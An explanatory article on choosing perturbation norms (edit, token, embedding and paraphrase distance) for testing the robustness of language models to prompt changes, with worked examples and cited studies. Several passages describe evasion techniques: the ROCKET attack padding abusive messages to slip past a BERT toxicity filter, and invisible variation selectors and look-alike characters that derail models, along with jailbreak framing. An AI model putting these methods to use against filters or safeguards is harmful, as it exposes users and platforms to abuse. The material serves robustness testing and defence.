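# Choosing a perturbation norm for prompts: edit distance, embedding distance and paraphrase equivalence

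## Why text has no natural small change

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and produces another text in reply. Users want its answers to stay correct despite small changes to the prompt, such as a typo, a doubled space or a different choice of words. A robustness test checks whether they do. The tester starts with a prompt that the model answers correctly, makes changed versions of it, called perturbations, and looks for ones that make the model fail.

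A tester must first decide how large a change to a prompt may be, which requires a rule for measuring the difference between two prompts. Researchers call this rule a perturbation norm. The term comes from research on images, where a reasonable rule was easy to find. For text, several rules are in use, and prompts that are close under one may not be close under another, so two testers can reach different verdicts on the same model.

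*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied meaning-preserving changes to widely used benchmarks, and average scores fell by as much as about 21%. Claude Opus 4.5, among the strongest models of late 2025, lost roughly 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from character typos alone. A single type of perturbation changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

### Small changes in images

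A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and each number can change by a small amount. Early work on image classifiers showed that a change too faint for a person to see can still make the classifier assign a different label. Researchers named such altered images adversarial examples.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should ignore changes too small for the image format to record. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every pixel changes by less than that, the classifier has no reason to change its answer. They then changed the classification of an image by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting each pixel by .007. That is the size of the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding after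 GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers.

Such a faint change to an image can work because its effects add up across pixels. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the products. If each of n pixels changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

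The tester measures such a change by subtracting one image from the other, pixel by pixel, and calculating the overall size of the differences. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three common measures of that size. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. In one extreme case, they made a classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer can detect. The norm stands in for the human eye, and *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) says that in the standard definition it captures the notion of an imperceptible change.

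Carlini and Wagner grant that no distance measure matches human perception exactly, and they add that each domain needs its own. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares two alterations of one photograph of a tennis ball. A nearly invisible alteration has an L2 size of 24.3, while one that removes the ball and leaves a strawberry has a size of only 23.2. The original photograph contains both objects, so the example is not clear-cut. Still, it shows that in images too, a smaller change can alter the meaning when a larger one doesn't, once the budget (the largest change the test allows) is big enough. Unlike text, though, images have a safe range of very small changes that are too faint to see and leave the correct answer as it was.

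### Where the comparison breaks down

A single prompt with three variants will serve as the example throughout.

| | Prompt | Change from the original | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | List the drugs that are safe in pregnancy. | | |
| Variant A | List the drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. | 2 characters, 1 word | No, the reverse |
| Variant B | Which medicines can be taken while pregnant? | every word | Nearly |
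| Variant C | List teh drugs that are safe in pregnancy. | 2 characters, 1 word | Yes |

Variants A and C are the same distance from the original, whether we count words or characters (counting the swapped letters in "teh" as two changes). But returning the original list for A would be a dangerous mistake, while returning a different list for C would be a silly one. Variant B shares no words with the original but asks for nearly the same thing. The meanings differ slightly because a doctor might say that a woman can take a certain medicine while pregnant without being willing to call it safe.

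The usual explanation, that text consists of discrete symbols, is incomplete because stored pixels also come in steps. But a pixel's 256 brightness levels are ordered, and neighbouring levels look alike. Words have no such order, so nothing lies halfway between "safe" and "unsafe". The steps in text are also larger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, and the smallest possible change moves one of them by one level. The original prompt above has 42 characters, and the smallest possible change adds, removes or replaces a whole character. A tester cannot spread a faint change over an entire sentence as Goodfellow and colleagues did over an image.

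Texts also differ in length, and subtraction needs two lists of the same length. In variant A, the two extra letters push everything after them two places to the right, so a position-by-position comparison would report a mismatch almost everywhere from "safe" onwards. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, lists the lack of an obvious distance between two sentences as one of two obstacles to applying the image method to text. The other is that words can't be varied by small amounts, whereas researchers find the nearest failing image by following gradients, which show how the output responds to slight changes in the input.

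In language, "all changes are perceptible" to a reader, according to *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) illustrate the same point with a line of Shakespeare in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Replacing "summer's day" with "winter's day" changes only one word and keeps the grammar sound, but it changes the meaning. Scattering misspellings through the line produces a large edit distance, though a reader can still recover the sense. Since an acceptable change to a text can't be defined as one that readers won't notice, they propose that testers state explicit constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and whether a reader would suspect tampering.

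A few changes to text, however, are invisible to readers. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalogue of 68 text perturbations, includes letters from other alphabets that look like the expected ones and zero-width characters that print nothing. These changes still do not give text a scale of small changes, because the computer treats a look-alike letter as a different symbol, and no series of progressively smaller changes connects it to the original.

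Tran had a language model judge whether perturbed texts kept their original meaning, over 313 pairs, and compared the judgments with edit distance. The rank correlation was −0.37. Larger edits preserved meaning somewhat less often, but the correlation is too weak to determine whether the texts in any particular pair mean the same thing, and A and C show why.

Models do not reliably notice when a small edit changes a prompt's meaning. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 programming problems and swapped a pivotal word in each, such as "max" for "min", then ran each model's code against the tests for the unaltered problem. Code that still passed had ignored the swap. With the function's descriptive name left in place, only 54% of the answers failed those tests. Even that figure may overstate how often the models noticed the swap, because some of the code may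 simply have been wrong. The models failed about 8 to 15% of the unaltered problems. A test that rewards a model just for keeping its answer would count ignoring the swap as robustness.

### Tokens and embeddings

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, the units the model works with. Each token may be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Spelling, capitals and spaces affect the split, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can be three different tokens.

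So the same change may differ in size for the reader and the model. Tran notes that a typo can break a familiar word into several rare fragments. A doubled space, which the reader passes over, can lengthen the token sequence. Conversely, in some of Tran's examples, swapping easily confused words leaves the number of tokens unchanged but still turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

The model next replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. A separate model, called an encoder, can produce a single embedding for the whole prompt. The numbers in an embedding can change slightly, so the arithmetic used for images applies again. But as *PerturbScore* (2023) points out, in language one can add a continuous change only to the embedding, not to the text itself.

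La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, work out what that limit means for word embeddings. The region within some distance of a word's embedding contains infinitely many points, but the vocabulary is finite, so almost none of them correspond to a word. A model that is robust over the whole region is also robust for the words inside it. But a model that fails the test may go wrong only at points that don't correspond to any word, in which case the test reports a weakness that no user could encounter. Nearby embeddings also don't guarantee a shared meaning, since "good" and "bad" can lie close together.

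### The perturbation set and the margin

The definitions that testers use do carry over from images, provided that a general distance takes the place of subtraction. Write x for the original prompt, x′ for a changed one and d(x, x′) for the size of the change. With a budget ε, the perturbation set is

B(x, ε) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε },

that is, every prompt that the chosen norm places within the budget. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses this definition and gives typical budgets for three choices of d: 1 to 5 tokens where only substitutions count, 1 to 10 where insertions and deletions count as well, and 0.05 to 0.2 for a distance between embeddings. No exchange rate connects the last range with the other two. A budget means nothing until the tester has named the norm.

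Often the more informative quantity is how far a prompt can change before the model fails. This is the robustness margin:

margin(x) = the smallest d(x, x′) over all valid x′ on which the model fails.

A perturbed prompt x′ is valid if it has the same correct answer as the original prompt x. Romanou and colleagues use a similar criterion, and also require that the change remove no information needed for the answer. If the model fails on the original, the margin is zero. If the margin is larger than ε, the model answers every valid prompt in the perturbation set correctly. A single failure at distance 5 shows that the margin is at most 5, but a nearer failure may exist.

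The older literature does not account for validity. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) defines a robustness radius as the shortest distance to any input that receives a different label. Work on text classifiers applies the same idea with other distances. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) counts substituted words, and *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) measures distance in embedding space. Ignoring validity is harmless for faint changes to an image, because they leave the correct label unchanged. With prompts, it would penalise good models. A model that reads "unsafe" correctly gives a different answer to variant A, and the older definition would count that as a failure at a distance of two characters.

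Strictly speaking, few of these rules are norms. Mathematicians call d a metric if it meets four conditions:

- The distance from a text to itself is zero.
- The distance between two different texts is greater than zero.
- The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x.
- A detour never shortens the way: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

A norm is narrower than a metric. It gives the length of a vector, and doubling the vector must double the length. Nobody can double a prompt in this sense or subtract one from another, so texts have no norm, although they can have a metric. (Even the L0 "norm" of image research is not a true norm, since doubling every entry leaves the number of nonzero entries unchanged.) Edit distance in its standard form meets all four conditions for a metric, but cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, breaks two of them.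 Two different texts may have embeddings that point the same way, which puts them at distance zero, and a detour can be shorter than the direct route, since two steps of 45 degrees have a distance of about 0.29 each while a single step of 90 degrees has a distance of 1. Maloyan therefore lets d be a metric, a pseudometric (in which different texts may lie at distance zero), or a looser measure of dissimilarity. Under a metric, two variants within ε of the original are never more than 2ε apart, but cosine distance does not guarantee this.

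Most work on prompts uses one of three candidates for d. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, counted in characters, tokens or words. Embedding distance is the distance between the vectors that an encoder produces for the two texts. Paraphrase equivalence is a yes-or-no test of whether two prompts ask for the same thing, however different their wording.

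## Deciding which changes the model should ignore

Before choosing one of these norms, a tester should write down the claim the test is meant to support. "This model is robust" is too vague to test. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits the claim into "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, and "robustness to what", the changes the system must withstand. It also calls for a limit on how far performance may fall, with a stricter limit where errors do more harm, as in clinical decisions. For the drug prompt, a usable claim might be that the answer names the same drugs, in any order or phrasing, when a user makes up to two typing slips in the question.

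The claim should also specify whether the changes are accidental or deliberate. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act treats these as separate duties. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) explains that the article's fourth paragraph concerns "errors, faults or inconsistencies" and its fifth concerns attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes the fifth as covering "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A test with random typos supports a claim about errors but provides little evidence about attacks. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act sets no metrics or thresholds, so the tester has to choose the norm.

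### Four sources of change

People who type or dictate a prompt make small errors but leave most of the text intact. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) simulates hitting a neighbouring key ("reaspn" for "reason"), swapping adjacent letters ("porblem"), and inserting fillers such as "um" or "you know". It applies these errors to 5% to 30% of the words. Edit distance suits such errors because it grows with the number of slips. Counting words works better for fillers, since "you know" adds nine characters, including the space after it, while a wrong key changes only one.

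Edit distance alone admits changes that nobody makes by accident, so the tester should restrict the edits to plausible typos. Even a plausible typo can change the right answer. For example, 5 and 6 are adjacent on the keyboard, and typing one instead of the other changes a dose. Paraphrase equivalence suits typing errors badly because it doesn't measure how much a prompt has changed. It accepts both a prompt with one typo and a prompt with twenty if they still ask for the same thing. Embedding distance does measure the size of a change, but the encoder may handle misspelt words poorly, and then the distance partly reflects the encoder's weakness.

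Edit distance is unsuitable when users word the same request differently, because an edit budget large enough to admit variant B would also admit variant A and many unrelated sentences. Paraphrase equivalence directly expresses the claim that the model should ignore such rewording. Embedding distance can help shortlist candidates. In Tran's comparison, its rank correlation with the judge's verdicts on meaning was 0.57, stronger than edit distance's but much too weak to replace the judge. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) has a language model vary each query at five levels: characters, words, syntax, full paraphrase and rambling (which can add many words without adding to the request).

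A model may handle one type of change well but not another. Romanou and colleagues took the most harmful change of each type and averaged the loss of accuracy over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 6.5% to word-level changes such as typos and altered spacing, but only 0.4% to paraphrases. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3% to word-level changes and 5.7% to paraphrases. A tester who used only paraphrases would have concluded that prompt changes barely affect Opus. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising the language, so rewordings by real users could reduce accuracy more.

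A developer who reformats a template changes its layout but keeps its words, for example by replacing dashes with numbers, replacing tabs with spaces, or reordering the fields in a JSON schema (a formal description of how data must be structured). The right norm for these changes is paraphrase equivalence restricted to a written list of layouts that all count as the same prompt. Edit distance overstates the changes, since new markers on a fifty-item list take at least fifty edits even though the developer made one decision. Embedding distance may understate them, because an encoder trained to capture meaning can place two layouts close together even if the tested model handles them very differently. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6% with the most harmful padding (extra quotation marks, spaces or newlines around the prompt) but on average lost nothing with paraphrases.

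Tran's judge rated all the formatting and padding changes as preserving meaning, but it often rejected rewritten JSON schemas even though they accepted exactly the same data as the originals. Although only a few pairs tested this, for structured formats, their rules are a better guide to equivalence than a judge of prose.

An adversary looks for any change that makes the model fail. The norm then has to describe what the adversary must keep unchanged, which depends on the adversary's goal.

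| Source of change | Norm that fits | Norm that does not | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing and transcription errors | Edit distance, restricted to plausible slips | Paraphrase equivalence | Twenty slips should count as a larger change than one |
| Users wording one request differently | Paraphrase equivalence, with embedding distance to shortlist | Edit distance | The same request can share no words with the original |
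| A developer reformatting a template | Paraphrase equivalence, restricted to listed layouts | Edit distance, embedding distance | One decision can cause many edits, and an encoder may overlook layout |
| An adversary with a message to get past a filter | Paraphrase equivalence, applied to the message | Edit distance | Extra edits cost the adversary little |
| An adversary seeking forbidden output | None | All three | The adversary has no original prompt to preserve |

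### Meaning, grammar, overlap and non-suspicion

A norm rarely captures everything a test requires of a changed prompt. Morris and colleagues illustrate each of their four constraints with an altered version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates that constraint.

| Constraint | Requirement | Line that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The text still means the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
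| Grammar | The change adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | The characters stay largely the same | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect tampering | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The last line keeps the sense, but "gonna" shows that it was altered, because the word was first recorded in 1806. Each constraint is a yes-or-no condition. An attack succeeds only if the model fails and the changed text meets every condition the tester has adopted. Edit distance measures overlap. Paraphrase equivalence is a form of the meaning constraint, and embedding distance approximates it. None of the three norms covers grammar or non-suspicion, so a tester who cares about those needs separate filters for them.

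The use decides which constraints matter. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar. Someone distributing an illegal PDF does not need to avoid suspicion, because the readers know that the file has been altered and don't mind. Methods of attack differ too: swapping in synonyms aims to satisfy all four constraints, misspelling gives up grammar, and free paraphrase gives up overlap. (Synonym attacks often miss that aim, as Morris and colleagues found when they asked human judges.)

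"Imperceptible" is therefore ambiguous for text. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates visual imperceptibility, where the text looks the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. Variant C is nearly imperceptible in the visual sense, and variant B in the semantic sense.

### Whether an attacker needs a small change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that researchers were defending image classifiers against attackers who obeyed a small norm for no practical reason. They set out five rules that an attacker might face:

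- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that no person can detect. They found no compelling real case.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker may change the input in any way that keeps its content. A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers will put up with it.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may supply anything that seems genuine, such as an advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant.
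- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may supply anything that delivers a payload, as a spammer does.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may supply anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Distance is measured from a starting point, and a spammer who writes a message from scratch doesn't have one. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who claim a security benefit to base their rules on at least one real system.

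*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) makes the same case for text. Someone posting abuse wants to get past a filter and still be understood, so fooling the filter, keeping the meaning and making few attempts matter more than small edits and fluent prose. The paper's attack, ROCKET, imitates such people by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing characters, splitting words with spaces, and adding distracting words.

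ROCKET was tested against filters built on BERT, an older language model. To fool a toxicity filter, it appended up to 180 copies of the word "peace". The average edit distance was about 1,080 characters, on one dataset for messages averaging only 14 words. Human raters still gave the results 1.98 out of 2 for keeping the abusive meaning. BERT-Attack, which substitutes words, changed only 22 to 31 characters on average but scored 0.35. A limit on edit distance would therefore have admitted BERT-Attack, which lost most of the abusive meaning, and excluded ROCKET, which kept it. Small edits can also preserve meaning. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, scored 1.45 with about 10 edits at its gentler setting.

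Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see no meaningful bound on how far an attacker may change a prompt in a jailbreak, where the prompt gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. In image classification, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a cat with a dog doesn't show that the classifier can be fooled, so a norm keeps the attacker's image close to the original cat. But a model should never produce harmful content whatever the prompt, so closeness to an original prompt is irrelevant.

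There are still reasons to limit the size of a change. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so attacks that contain them are weak against real systems. A message ending in 180 copies of "peace" would be unlikely to pass a check for repetition. Chen and colleagues agree that spam and fake news work better when they read fluently, and that small changes matter when developers use the examples as training data.

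Gilmer and colleagues note that a small norm also lets researchers label new inputs automatically, by assuming that anything close enough to a labelled input has the same label. This argument is weak for text, as variant A shows. A size limit makes sense when a person or a filter stands between the attacker and the model, or when the test concerns accidents, but in other cases it mostly makes the test miss attacks that work.

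### Where the answer should change

Some changes should alter the answer even though they preserve the meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the correct label. Paraphrase equivalence is therefore the wrong norm for any task about the wording itself. For example, a model asked to correct a sentence's spelling should not ignore the typos in it.

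In other tasks, a tiny edit can change both the meaning and the correct answer. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) note in *Elephant in the Room* that anyone could "attack" a classifier of film or restaurant reviews by replacing "amazing" with "awful" or adding "not", but the classifier should change its label in these cases. They therefore require that the original label still be correct, as a condition separate from similarity.

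A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when the meaning has flipped. *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) treats this as a separate kind of attack. A tester can catch it with a second list, of changes the model must respond to, scored separately from the changes it should ignore. For the drug prompt, variant A belongs on this second list and variant C on the list of changes to ignore.

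It is harder to decide whether the model should ignore added context. One family of changes in Tran's catalogue puts a persona or a note of urgency before the request, and the judge often treated the result as a different message. A persona should not change which option is correct in a multiple-choice exam. But a user who adds "I am a pharmacist" to the drug prompt may reasonably expect more detail, so the tester might require the answer to include the same drugs but let the explanation vary.

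### Which part of the prompt may change

Deployed prompts usually have several parts. A medical assistant's prompt might contain an instruction, some worked examples, a drug leaflet, the user's question and the formatting that separates them. Which parts to vary depends on who might change them. Users make typos in their questions, but not in the instruction, which the developer wrote and checked. A developer may rewrite the instruction, the examples or the formatting, and an adversary may control only a document that the model reads.

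*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) tests general knowledge and school mathematics by putting typos only in the problem text, leaving the system prompt and answer-format markers unchanged. In programming tasks, it puts typos only in the docstring, the plain-language description of what the code should do, because a typo in the code itself could break the program and make the cause of a failure unclear. Tran changes only the question in a multiple-choice test, not the answer options. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) instead alters the model's source articles by scrambling letters, deleting words, substituting synonyms or paraphrasing. Deleting words from an article can remove a fact that the right answer needs. The same risk arises whenever a perturbation may change the user's data.

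The tester has to settle this before setting a budget, because the size of a change depends on the text it is measured against. A budget of 5% of the characters allows two edits to the 42-character drug question. If the same question is part of a 4,000-character prompt and the budget covers the whole prompt, 5% allows 200 edits, enough to replace the question.

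## Measuring the change by edits to the text

A budget of two edits means little until the tester has said what counts as one edit, and testers differ on this.

### Hamming and Levenshtein distance

Hamming distance, the simplest count, is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. The distance between "the" and "teh" is 2 because their second and third letters differ. Hamming distance is undefined for texts of different lengths, so it can't compare the drug question with variant A, which is two characters longer.

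Levenshtein distance, the standard form of edit distance, allows insertions, deletions and substitutions. Many methods for proving robustness allow only substitutions because they need fixed-length inputs, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*.

A computer finds the distance by solving shorter versions of the problem first. Write D(i, j) for the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. If one of the two pieces is empty, the distance is the length of the other piece, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Otherwise

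D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the last characters of the two pieces match and 1 if they differ. The first option deletes a character and the second inserts one. The third keeps a matching character or substitutes a different one. For "the" (rows) and "teh" (columns), the rule gives this table:

| | empty | t | e | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **empty** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
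| **t** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **h** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **e** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right cell holds the answer, 2. The cells above it, to its left and diagonally before it all hold 1, and moving from any of them to the last cell adds one edit.

Typing "teh" for "the" is one slip, so many testers use Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which counts a swap of neighbouring characters as a single edit. It adds a fourth option, D(i−2, j−2) + 1, which applies when the last two characters of one piece are those of the other in reverse order. For "teh" and "the", this option gives D(1, 1) + 1 = 1.

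In this simple form, the version with swaps is not quite a metric, because going through an intermediate string can take fewer edits than going directly. One swap turns "ca" into "ac", and one insertion turns "ac" into "abc", for a total of two edits. Going directly from "ca" to "abc" takes three, because the rule does not allow inserting a letter between two that were just swapped.

### Units, operations, costs and length

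A tester can count edits in bytes, characters, tokens or words. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three, so the same byte budget is tighter for Chinese. Counting in words gives a typo the same size as replacing the whole word. A typo can even be larger in words than in characters. Deleting the space in "in pregnancy" is one character edit but two word edits, because one word disappears and the other changes.

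The allowed operations should match the claim under test. A tester who permits only substitutions excludes missed keys and doubled letters, which are common slips. Each operation usually has a weight of 1, but a tester may give a lower weight to hitting a neighbouring key than a distant one, since the first mistake is more likely. If insertions and deletions have different weights, the distance from x to y may differ from the distance from y to x.

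Dividing edit distance by text length makes prompts of different sizes comparable. *KeySense* (2026), a study of ten-finger typing on touchscreens, divides the word-level edit distance by the length of the text participants were trying to type. It also reports character error rates of 3.2% on an ordinary on-screen keyboard and 4.6% with the new system. In the 42-character drug question, those rates amount to between one and two edits, which is a reasonable limit for accidental slips on a touchscreen.

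The number of edits divided by the original's length can exceed 1 when the new text is much longer, so some testers divide by the length of the longer text instead. That keeps the result between 0 and 1 but again breaks the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Going from "ab" to "aba" and then to "ba" gives a distance of 1/3 for each step, or 2/3 in total, while going directly from "ab" to "ba" gives 2/2, or 1.

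For the running example, the choices give these results:

| Distance from the original | A: "unsafe" | B: "Which medicines…" | C: "teh" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming, characters | none | none | 2 |
| Levenshtein, characters | 2 | 27 | 2 |
| Levenshtein with swaps, characters | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Levenshtein, words | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Levenshtein, characters, divided by the longer text | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

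Variant B scores 27, although it has 44 characters and shares no word with the original. One shortest sequence of edits leaves 20 characters unchanged. Eight of them are the shared run " pregnan", which starts with a space, and the other 12 are letters and spaces that happen to match.

### The case for and against counting edits

Two testers who use the same rules will always get the same edit distance. The calculation needs no language model, so a new model version cannot change the result. Comparing the original with variant B means filling in 43 × 45 = 1,935 cells, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. Edit distance can also be used in proofs, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues have certified some small text classifiers against every change of one or two characters.

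These qualities make edit distance useful for fair comparisons. In *SALMAN*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) rank inputs by how much a model distorts the distances between them from its first layer to its last. To check the ranking, they took the 1% of inputs ranked most robust and the 1% ranked least robust. They edited both groups by the same Levenshtein distance, using deletions, insertions and swaps, and compared the model's output embeddings before and after.

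For BERT on sentences from film reviews, the cosine similarity was 0.991 in the robust group and 0.871 in the other. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.987 and 0.916. If the edit distances had not been equal, larger edits to one group could have explained the gap. Part of the gap may still reflect which words the edits changed, since edits of equal distance can affect a sentence differently.

The main objection to edit distance is that it ignores meaning, as variants A and C showed. Counting a swap as one edit puts them at different distances from the original, but for a reason unrelated to meaning. Paraphrases count as much larger changes. Replacing "pregnancy" with "racehorses" takes at most 10 edits, so a question about horses is much closer to the original than variant B is.

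Some misspellings leave the intended meaning uncertain. "Hypetension" is one edit from both "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure). *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centric language model, reports a set of 10,000 prompts built around such cases, though the final training run did not include them. The desired response was to ask for clarification when a guess could mislead. The set excluded misspellings with an obvious correction, such as "teh". A test that requires a model to answer every misspelled prompt as it answered the original would penalise it for asking a sensible question.

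### How one typo can change several tokens

A single-character edit often changes more than one token, because a typo can break a familiar word into fragments. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this with five tokenizers in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. Substituting one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

They also report that corrupting 10% of characters changes six to ten times as many tokens as deleting 10% of words. But corrupting the characters takes several times as many edits, so the ratio exaggerates the effect of a single typo, and the figures per edit are the fairer comparison.

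The damage a typo does depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares models with different tokenizers, found that tokenizers that store whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to errors such as "doctro" for "doctor". Tokenizers that work with smaller pieces divide the misspelt word more consistently.

A budget counted in each model's own tokens gives different models different tests. Suppose a typo changes two tokens for one model and four for another. A budget of four tokens allows two such typos for the first model but only one for the second. To avoid this, a tester can measure every prompt with a single reference tokenizer, which need not belong to any of the models under test. The choice of tokenizer still affects the result, so the tester has to say which one was used. Counting characters or words instead avoids this dependence on a tokenizer.

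Token distance explains some of the differences between models. Tao and colleagues added character noise to the inputs of nine encoders and compared how quickly their performance fell. The performance curves varied by about 14% across all nine, but by only 6% to 9% within groups that shared a tokenizer. But the number of changed tokens isn't a reliable measure of harm. When a word edit and a character edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit moved the embedding about three times as far.

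The same text can also be split into different tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* treats this re-splitting separately from typos, which alter the visible text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark with every character as its own token. This changed nearly every token but left the character edit distance at zero. Such a big change in tokens need not do much harm to a large model. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, dropped from 58.9% to 24.0%.

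### Characters that readers cannot see

Replacing the Latin "a" in "safe" with its Cyrillic lookalike is one edit, and so is inserting a zero-width space. Either can change how the tokenizer splits the word.

Zhuo and colleagues wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a language model. They followed every visible character with variation selectors, which are invisible characters normally used to choose between versions of a symbol. This turned "the" into six tokens. With one selector after each character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, and with three it fell to 2.2%. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell much less, from 94.4% to 88.5% with one selector and 70.6% with three.

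The mildest version of this method takes 42 insertions on the drug question, more than the 27 edits between the original and variant B, although a reader would see no difference. Whether an invisible change counts as small therefore depends on how often the tester repeats it.

Software can undo many of these changes by normalising the text, which means rewriting equivalent characters in a standard form. For example, "é" can be stored as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. One standard form, NFC, turns the pair into the single character. A stronger form, NFKC, also converts full-width letters and ligatures into ordinary letters. Neither form replaces a Cyrillic letter with its Latin lookalike, which requires a separate table of confusable characters. The tester also needs a filter to remove variation selectors and zero-width spaces, which both forms leave in place.

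Normalisation can also damage a prompt. NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105, and removing some invisible characters can change how letters join in Persian. The tester should therefore check that the cleaned prompt still asks for the same thing.

The timing of normalisation also matters. If the tester normalises both texts before measuring the distance, every change that normalisation removes has size zero and fits within any budget. If the deployed system normalises its input, the test should normalise the prompts in the same way before the model receives them. Otherwise, the model should receive the raw characters, because users and attackers can send them.

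### Restricting where the edits fall

An ordinary edit budget limits the number of edits but lets them all fall in one word. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) found in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* that making three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as making one edit in each of 50% of them. The totals are similar, at 60 and 50 edits per hundred words, but a word with three errors is much harder to recover than a word with one.

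*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes RobEn, a defence against a perturbation set that limits the edits to each word. An attacker may make one edit in every word but can't change its first or last letter. A long prompt can therefore contain many typos, while each word stays close to its original spelling. The number of possible combinations multiplies with every word, so a tester can't run a model on all of them.

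RobEn avoids this by grouping words that share possible typos and replacing each word with a code for its group. Most misspelt versions of a sentence then turn into the same few coded sentences, so the tester can check every one. Across six classification tasks, a BERT classifier with RobEn was right on all allowed variants for an average of 71.3% of inputs. A classifier with a spelling corrector was right on an average of 35.3% when tested with a simple search for harmful typos. Its score over all allowed variants could be lower, because the search may have missed some failures. However, a classifier with RobEn can no longer distinguish words in the same group.

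Even this strict rule allows changes that reverse the meaning. Changing one letter in the middle of "prescribe" gives "proscribe", so a doctor who recommends a drug becomes one who forbids it.

Other restrictions are meant to make the errors realistic. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) left the first and last letters of a word unchanged when inserting or deleting characters, and replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Their basic typing errors lowered BERT's score for classifying questions from 90.4 to between 76 and 79.

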